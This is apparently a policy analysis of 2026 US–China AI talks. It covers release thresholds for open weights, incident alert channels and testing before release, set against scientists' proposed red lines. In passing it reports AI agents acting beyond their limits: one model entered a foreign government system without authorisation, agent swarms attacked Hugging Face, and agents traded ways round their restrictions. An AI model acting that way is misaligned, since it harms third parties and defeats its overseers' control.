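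The two aims do overlap in hacking, where Beijing is worried about its own defences. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese model of similar ability would be valuable to the state and dangerous in the hands of a gang, so officials would have two reasons not to let a company release its weights. Uren similarly doubts that Beijing will stay comfortable with companies openly releasing powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

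### Could Chinese rules take in a duty to withhold weights?

China doesn't appear to have such a duty now. If a general one were in force, so many flagship models probably would not have been released with official praise in the second half of 2026. But the government already has parts of a system it could build on.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require providers to assess their models, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. Regulators could add tests for hacking and biological misuse. The 2026 framework envisages three layers of checks. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes them as self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and spot checks by regulators. For open-weight models, the last two would have to happen before the weights are published.

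A new law could require models to pass specified tests before developers publish their weights, and could use the legal experts' top tier for models that fail. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into AI legislation. In November the state planning agency promised to speed up that legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which includes publishing the weights.

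They would also have to decide who can block the release of a model's weights. CnAISDA, as Singer and colleagues described it, is too weak to do this. The internet regulator has experience making companies test their models. The commerce ministry can restrict exports and might be able to act sooner, but its officials would judge what China loses by sharing a model, whereas the scientists want someone to judge how much harm the model could do.

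## What have Washington and the official US–China talks taken up?

By late November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Washington also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. But neither government had publicly proposed withholding the weights of models above a certain capability level, and the official American position since 2025 has been to encourage open weights.

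### American policy on open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights for now. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks and work out which warning signs would justify a policy change, such as limiting access to some models.

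NTIA's warning signs are fairly close to the early-warning thresholds that the scientists proposed in Venice that September. The main difference is who would have to respond. NTIA's signs would have prompted officials to reconsider their policy, while the scientists' thresholds would have required a developer to show that its model was safe. NTIA didn't set a level for any of its warning signs.

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered model weights, but only those of the most advanced closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to a customer in China, but not to publish them online, where anyone in China could download them. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have widened the exemption. The Trump administration announced in May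 2025 that it would scrap the rule, just before companies had to comply.

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, supports open weights. It argues that they help start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and that the leading open models could become global standards, so the United States should want those models to be American. The plan leaves the decision to publish to the developer. It also tells CAISI, the government's testing centre, to work with developers on evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks. These evaluations could show that a model is dangerous, but the plan gives the government no power to stop the developer from publishing the weights.

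American measures in 2026 remained voluntary. The June order that GCSP described rejects mandatory licensing. On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

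In Oxford, the scientists had asked for independent audits, so the accord gives them part of what they wanted. An auditor might notice, for example, that a company had skipped its own hacking tests. Meta and Nvidia have both published weights, so the minimum standards could usefully require certain tests before publication. But Reuters doesn't describe any capability level at which a company would have to withhold a model.

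Neither the Action Plan nor Reuters' account of the accord cites the scientists' red lines. None of these American measures sets a release threshold. The ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which some officials were reportedly considering in July, wouldn't have set one either. It would have depended on a model's country of origin rather than its capabilities, and criminals would have ignored it.

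### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

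The two delegations had therefore come to discuss different problems. Neither government's statement mentioned the red lines that the scientists had signed in Beijing two months earlier. The presidents agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons that November, and the two governments held no further dedicated talks on AI safety until 2026.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led on AI for the American side. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety.

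It isn't clear what this protocol was. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the governments had agreed at the summit to start a new round of talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that the leaders had discussed an official dialogue but hadn't formalised it. Both accounts could be right if the presidents agreed to talk and left the arrangements for later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit announced that Xi would visit Washington in the fall, which gave officials a few months to settle the arrangements.

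Bessent thought the talks were possible because the United States was ahead, and he doubted they would happen if China were leading. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes him as wanting to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll them out to the world. This is a poor way to persuade Beijing to accept a shared rule, because a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to write the standards while it was still ahead.

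The United States may also have wanted talks for reasons that had little to do with limits on AI. The former American officials in Chow's article argued that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington could gain that insight without restricting its own models.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Four days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

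The Chinese account was much shorter. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, is about trade except for one sentence at the end, which says the teams also held dialogues on AI. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal.

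Stanciuc also reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks. This probably helped the talks, since American restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva. The talks also went ahead less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which Beijing denied. Both governments seem to have wanted the talks enough to keep them separate from their other disputes, at least for a while.

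Xi arrived in Washington later that week. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing the incident channel and a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), with the next exchange due by November.

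China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the communication mechanism for AI incidents and the November dialogue in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel is the firmest result of the 2026 talks because both governments announced it in their own words. Bessent had proposed it publicly less than a week earlier, so officials can agree quickly on something that requires little of either side.

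The White House called the forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The different names do no harm to a discussion forum, but the two governments would need to word a release threshold much more carefully, because a difference between the English and Chinese texts could decide whether a developer may publish a model.

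American officials also made clear that they were not seeking strict rules. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

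Kratsios would presumably oppose the international body that the scientists proposed in Venice to coordinate national AI safety authorities. His objection applies less to a shared release threshold, which could be two national laws with the same number, each enforced by its own government. Trump's reluctance is the bigger obstacle because it applies to national rules too.

### When would a government send an alert?

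Neither government had publicly defined a reportable incident by mid-November. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they also hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The American description of the channel had changed slightly since September, when Bessent spoke in New York of incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was describing it as a way to report "serious incidents" involving a country's models.

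OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It is unclear whether this incident was serious. The model had got into a foreign government's system, but it seems to have done little harm, and the victim was neither China nor the United States.

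The July attack on Hugging Face was worse. Lim and Kok describe it as the work of an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. American officials might have kept quiet about it, reasoning that it didn't threaten China, but Chinese officials would surely have wanted to know that such a swarm was loose on the internet.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early. Sun thought the channel's main advantage was that it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first.

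The scientists' red lines could help officials decide when to issue an alert. A model copying itself without approval, or carrying out a costly cyberattack by itself, would be a sensible case for one. The red lines are easier to apply to an incident than to a release, because officials would be judging something that had already happened rather than predicting what strangers might do with a model.

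Open weights complicate the channel, though. Bessent described each country as warning the other about incidents involving its own models. That works when the developer runs the model and can see what it does. But if a gang used a published Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing and the developer might both be unaware of it. The hospital would find out first, so Washington would have to alert Beijing.

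The channel also depends on companies, which usually learn about an incident before their governments do. Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a missing element. OpenAI chose to disclose its incidents, but another company might not, and its government would then have no warning to pass on.

Even a well-defined channel may fail in a crisis. Lim and Kok point out that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. The two governments could test the AI channel with minor incidents, so that officials are used to answering before a serious one happens.

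### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Testing before release entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The speech also covered the incident channel and keeping human judgement in command of AI. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, lists the same topics.

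This is the closest the official talks have come to what the scientists asked for in London. But "exchange best practices" doesn't commit anyone to testing. Bessent also didn't say whether testers should treat open-weight models differently, or what should happen to a model that does badly in testing.

It was also an American expectation that the Chinese government hadn't publicly shared. EconoTimes notes that China's summary of the September agreement didn't list testing before release. The omission doesn't show that Beijing objects, because TC260's own guidance envisages checks by third parties and regulators. Chinese officials may have been waiting to see what the Americans had in mind.

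### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The article doesn't mention testing, model releases or the incident channel.

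Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview, Bessent described the new understanding as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". A defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might violate the broader version but not the narrower one. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, though Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one. For now it's best to treat this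 as an American report of an understanding between the presidents.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two countries' leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but didn't explain what these would be. The phrase doesn't appear in Xinhua's account or in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview. BigGo Finance also wrote that the two sides had agreed to maintain their trade truce, while Reuters thought that decision had been left for the next summit. The claim about guardrails is therefore too poorly supported to rely on.

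Once again, the dialogue continued despite a dispute over technology. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, but the presidents still talked about AI.

It's less clear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments hadn't announced a date for the exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted it as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

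### How this compares with the London statement

The table compares the scientists' April 2026 requests with what the two governments had publicly done or said by late November. "Absent" means that no public account of the talks mentions the request. Officials may have discussed some of these subjects in private.

| London request | Status | What the governments had done or said |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China take special responsibility for coordination | Taken up | They set up an official dialogue on AI |
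| Countries share information about threats | Partly taken up | They agreed on an incident channel but hadn't publicly defined an incident |
| Developers test models before deployment | Partly taken up | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods |
| Each country builds its own capacity to test models | Partly taken up | CAISI tests models in the US, and TC260's guidance envisages checks in China, but each country did this separately |
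| Trusted defenders get early access to models | Partly taken up | The US Treasury worked with large banks to fix security flaws, but the two countries announced nothing joint |
| Governments and developers set thresholds for hacking ability | Absent | Neither government proposed a level |
| Developers delay the release of models above a threshold | Absent | American policy leaves the decision to developers |
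| A legal compact makes the thresholds binding | Absent | The American accord is voluntary |
| Developers filter dangerous biology out of open-weight models' training data | Absent | No public discussion |
| Developers of closed models verify users and strengthen refusals on biology | Absent | No public discussion |
| Governments coordinate on screening DNA orders | Absent | The US Action Plan calls for screening at home |
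| Authorities oversee biological capabilities in tiers | Absent | No public discussion |

The governments have taken up the scientists' requests that involve talking and sharing information, but none that would make a developer wait. Biology is missing from the public record of the talks, even though neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons and the scientists had given biology about as much attention as hacking.

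The official talks have also given more attention to human control of AI than the London statement did. Xi raised it in Shenzhen, and Bessent put human judgement on the agenda. Chinese guidance already used such language before IDAIS existed, so this is weak evidence of the scientists' influence. None of the public accounts of the talks credits the scientists or mentions their red lines. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described a network of unofficial US–China talks under way before the Washington summit, so officials could have picked up similar ideas from many people.

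### Could testing before release lead to a threshold?

Testing is the most promising opening, because two governments can't share a threshold until they agree on how to measure what a model can do. They can also begin without restricting anyone. An exchange about testing could develop in four steps:

1. Each government explains how it tests models for a danger such as hacking.
2. Testers in both countries run the same test on a model whose weights are already public, and compare their results.
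3. Each government warns the other before a developer in its country publishes a model that scores above an agreed level.
4. Each government makes developers withhold the weights of models above that level until they have dealt with the danger.

Bessent's speech covers only the exchange of methods. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. Comparing results on a public model would be a modest next step, and more informative than a general discussion of best practices.

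Advance warning would be harder to agree on but might help a good deal. The two governments could use the incident channel for it if they were willing to report planned releases of dangerous models. Suppose Beijing told Washington three weeks ahead that a Chinese developer would publish a model with strong hacking abilities. American banks and hospitals would have some time to fix their most obvious security flaws, and the developer wouldn't have to cancel the release. Beijing might hesitate because Washington could use the warning to lobby against the release or to restrict the developer. American officials would have similar worries about warning Beijing.

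Withholding weights would require a much bigger change of policy than exchanging testing methods. The United States can't credibly ask China to hold back dangerous models while leaving its own developers free to publish theirs, so it would need a binding rule at home, as would China. The two governments could easily exchange testing methods for years without either passing such a rule, especially if officials regarded the exchange itself as the achievement.

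After Shenzhen, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, which is the problem a release threshold would address. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead helps defenders, but it doesn't remove released weights from the internet. If he is right about the danger, the United States has a strong interest in getting China to withhold the next such model, and would probably have to offer the same restraint in return.

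The Miami summit could show whether the two governments want to go further. They could name a danger to test for, or ask CAISI and a Chinese laboratory to compare results on one public model. Either step would give them a basis for a threshold. Another promise to exchange best practices would leave them about where they were in November.

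## What limited the scientists' effect on governments?

Withholding model weights would have required each government to give up something it valued, and this probably limited the scientists' influence more than anything else. Their lack of access, their vague wording and the distrust between the two countries also hindered them, but each explains less than it first seems to. The two governments began to act in 2026, after AI systems had done alarming things, and even then they acted mostly on requests that required them to give up little.

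### Did the signatories lack influence?

The IDAIS participants had no mandate from any government, and no one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed their statements from 2023 to 2025, so an official in Washington could ignore the statements without upsetting anyone powerful.

If the scientists' effect on governments was limited mainly because they had too few backers and connections, a similar appeal with more of both should have achieved more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a rough test of this. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. They wanted governments to agree on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026.

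By mid-2026 the campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 people, roughly ten times as many as a typical IDAIS statement, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and all four founders of IDAIS. The Call also reached companies that IDAIS had not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind signed it, and Z.ai signed as a company. But Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had not endorsed it.

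The organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months and worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The Call also contributed to a London meeting of more than 140 officials, executives and researchers, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

Even so, governments had announced no such agreement by late November 2026. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That timetable would end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

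The closest thing to a result came in September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed a statement on controlling advanced AI. The campaign had suggested that willing states could issue a joint statement to launch treaty negotiations, but this one did not launch any. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

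The Call is an imperfect test of scientists' influence, though, because it asked for a binding international agreement within about fifteen months, which is very fast for a treaty, and endorsed no particular red lines. The organisers give examples, and one would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would presumably cover publishing their weights. But they leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them collect signatures, but it gave governments less to adopt.

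China is a better test because the scientists had good access to officials there. Official guidance repeated many of their warnings, but the government kept encouraging developers to publish weights. Better access in Washington might likewise have made officials more concerned about the dangers without leading them to impose any new duty on developers.

### Did the missing tests matter?

In their 2024 statement, published by IDAIS, the scientists asked for money for red-teaming and automated evaluations so that testing would keep pace with AI. But they didn't specify a test for any of the red lines, so an official who agreed with every line would still have had no rule to copy. The requests that governments have since taken up, such as an official dialogue and an incident channel, don't require such a test, which fits the idea that missing tests limited the scientists' influence.

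Governments often start with a vague aim and write the technical rule themselves. By July 2026, the British and American testing institutes could compare models' hacking abilities on a simulated company network. If the American or Chinese government had badly wanted a hacking threshold for withholding model weights, its experts could have proposed a first version.

The American government also showed in mid-2026 that it could hold back a model without a published test. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic.

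This was a kind of capability threshold, set by an administration that otherwise preferred voluntary measures. Officials treated one model's capabilities as the danger level and held back the next model that reached it. This was close to the delayed release the scientists had recommended in London in April, though Fortune doesn't connect the two.

The missing tests may matter more for sharing a threshold. Fortune found that the administration had acted "with few rules or transparency". A Chinese regulator couldn't apply the same standard without knowing what it was, and might reasonably suspect that Washington would change it whenever convenient. The American restrictions also applied to closed models, which the companies could release more widely later, so they set no precedent for a developer that wants to publish its weights.

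### What each government would give up

Publishing weights helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so a release threshold would reduce China's influence. The United States worries more about losing its lead. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, even as he announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

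The official talks support this explanation, since nothing the two governments have agreed on has required either to give up a product or plan.

That explanation is incomplete for two reasons. First, the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI must have been expensive for both companies, so Washington will accept that kind of expense when a danger looks immediate enough. Second, a ban on publishing models that help people make a virus should have been among the easiest requests to grant, yet none appears in the public accounts of the US–China talks.

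A likelier reason that officials neglected biology is that they had not had a scare involving it. The AI incidents that made news in 2026 were mostly about hacking. Governments seem to resist a threshold in normal times because of its cost, and they stop resisting when something frightens them.

### Distillation and chip controls

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the agencies alleged "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale.

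China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the charge groundless but also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. It complained of double standards, because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies.

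The two governments therefore disagree more about whether distillation is wrong than about whether it happens. The ministry's complaint about double standards is only partly justified, because Chinese developers had published the weights of the models in question for anyone to use, whereas American companies sell access to theirs and try to control how customers use it.

The dispute makes a release threshold harder to discuss. If a Chinese company distils a closed American model and publishes the new model's weights, some abilities that the American company kept behind safeguards become free to everyone. An American official would then have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to want the Chinese weights withheld. Officials in Beijing know this, so they may suspect a commercial motive even when an American proposal is entirely about safety.

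Chip controls create similar suspicion. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says exporters now need a licence to supply such chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported the rule on 17 November. The rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

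These controls probably mean that China would lose more under a release threshold. A company that keeps its weights private needs enough chips to run the model for all its customers. If it publishes the weights, customers supply their own chips. A Chinese company short of chips therefore has more to lose from withholding its weights than an American company does, and the November rule makes it harder for the Chinese company to rent chips abroad.

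The rule also requires new licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, a plausible place for neutral testing of Chinese and American models. American companies there have an exemption, but a testing centre trusted by both governments might need the US government's permission to buy its computers.

The two governments kept making other agreements, so distrust alone probably doesn't explain why they reached none on releases. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI in the same statement. Less than three weeks later both governments announced the incident channel. The chip rule didn't stop the talks either, though CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new curbs to test relations.

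Distrust also can't fully explain why neither country restricted its own developers, since a domestic release rule doesn't require trust in anyone abroad. Distrust seems to matter mainly because a government has less reason to adopt such a rule if it expects its rival to keep publishing equally dangerous models.

### Could either side check the other?

The inability to verify compliance is a fairly poor explanation for the scientists' limited effect on governments, though it is often a good reason to refuse an arms control agreement. Published models are easy to check, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear pledge with almost no way to verify it. Governments seem willing to go without verification when they have little reason to cheat and little to lose if the other side does.

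The scientists also wanted limits on what companies build or use internally, but compliance with those would be harder to check. The distillation dispute gives some idea of why. An American company may notice suspicious questions arriving from thousands of accounts, but it can't see what a laboratory in Hangzhou did with the answers.

### Trump and Xi

The two presidents talk about AI differently. On the day of their Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping its development "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). In November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, complained that Trump seemed to care only about beating China. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) found in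 *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that other Western leaders also thought Washington was reluctant to address AI's risks.

Trump's views matter greatly for future policy, since a binding American rule is unlikely without his support, but they explain less about the past. In 2024, under a president more open to regulation, the Commerce Department's advisers also recommended against restricting open weights for the time being, even though the Oxford and Beijing statements were available by then. Trump's administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI despite his opposition to guardrails.

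Xi's call for human control of AI also does not commit him to withholding model weights. "Human control" concerns who directs an AI system, so a model is still under human control when a criminal downloads it and tells it to attack a hospital. Xi can therefore call for human control and encourage companies to publish their weights without contradicting himself, which is roughly what he has done.

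### Critics in both countries

Many Americans doubt that these talks are worth having. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on advanced AI is impossible, partly because people often see China itself as the threat. One worry is that Chinese researchers would learn things that help them catch up, such as how American laboratories bring out a model's hidden abilities. Another is that American companies would obey a joint rule and Chinese companies wouldn't.

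Concern about leaks is a good reason for care in joint technical work, but it's a weaker objection to IDAIS, whose statements anyone can read. A Chinese developer that wants American know-how has much better sources than a scientists' declaration. Some former American officials also value the talks for what they reveal about China. Chow quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, as saying that those who cut themselves off can't understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument may reassure American sceptics, but it won't make Chinese officials more willing to talk.

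The worry about slowing American companies applies more to a general slowdown than to a release threshold, which would still let American developers train and sell closed models. Those that publish weights would lose something, but so would their Chinese competitors if both governments enforced the threshold.

Chinese critics, by contrast, worry that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned. Thorbecke finds this worry understandable, since Washington has used "national security" to justify blacklisting Chinese companies. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal on slowing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal, but doing so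 would give Yuyuan Tantian a new example of containment.

The Chinese critics have a strong case on open weights, because a release threshold would favour the country that was ahead even though it would apply to everyone.

People who support the talks reply that some dangers threaten both countries. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua distinguishes the competition over chips and models from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents. Analysts told ABC that terrorism is also a shared risk. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that defining urgent safety concerns together could help keep AI under human control despite the competition.

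This reply is convincing for biology, because a rule against publishing models that help people make pathogens wouldn't preserve anyone's commercial lead. It is less convincing for hacking, because the skills that help a model find security flaws also make it good at programming, which is among the most valuable things these models do. The scientists could partly answer the Chinese objection by proposing a hacking threshold that rises as defences improve, which would delay Chinese developers without holding them at one level forever.

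### Did incidents matter more than statements?

The scientists' statements in Venice and Shanghai didn't restart the official talks, which had stopped after May 2024. Chow reports that high-level concern rose in both countries after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The two presidents discussed AI at their summit in May.

The scientists' London statement and Mythos came in the same few weeks, so the dates alone don't show which led to talks. Mythos is the better explanation, because the scientists' earlier warnings had produced no comparable reaction. The summit might also have led to talks without the statement or Mythos.

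More incidents followed. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki in the spring and posted about 18,000 times, exchanging ways to get around their restrictions. The attack on Hugging Face came later, and Khalid points out that neither incident involved a Chinese model. By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting.

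*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the statement that leaders signed in September, also began with recent events. It described AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real systems without authorisation, and only then mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

Incidents also seem to have influenced which measures governments chose. The swarms ran on OpenAI's models and under its control, so the obvious lessons were to test more carefully and report accidents, not to withhold weights.

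Frightened governments still needed ideas, and many of the ideas they turned to resemble the scientists' requests. The table compares some of them with the September statement and with a declaration that nine governments and several companies signed in Paris in November (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

| Scientists' request | September call | Paris declaration |
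|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Mandatory, with independent evaluators | A common framework for evaluating advanced models |
| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious incidents | Rapid alerts, and work on classifying incidents |
| An international body | States should "explore" creating one | Relies on existing networks |
| Capability thresholds | The new body would convene states when models cross them | No shared limits |
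| Limits on dangerous open weights | Not mentioned | Developers acknowledge that people can remove safeguards |

The idea of an international body that enables verification and responds to thresholds is very close to what the scientists proposed in Venice, and could plausibly have come from there. The Global Call's page cites the 2024 red lines as a precedent, and its organisers spent a year talking to diplomats, including some from countries that later signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio's organisation LawZero supported the Paris text. But neither text mentions IDAIS. The Paris declaration lists several earlier efforts it builds on, including the companies' Seoul commitments, so officials could have found most of these ideas in those.

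The United States and China signed neither text, although Bessent took part in the Paris meeting. The scientists may therefore have had the most influence on the governments least able to address the problem. CeSIA, a French non-profit that helps run the Global Call, said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement.

Even the governments that signed in Paris asked for less on open weights than the scientists had at Oxford in 2023. The scientists had wanted every copy of a dangerous system shut down. The developers in Paris promised to be able to shut down only the model operations "within their control". These developers included Mistral, which publishes weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.
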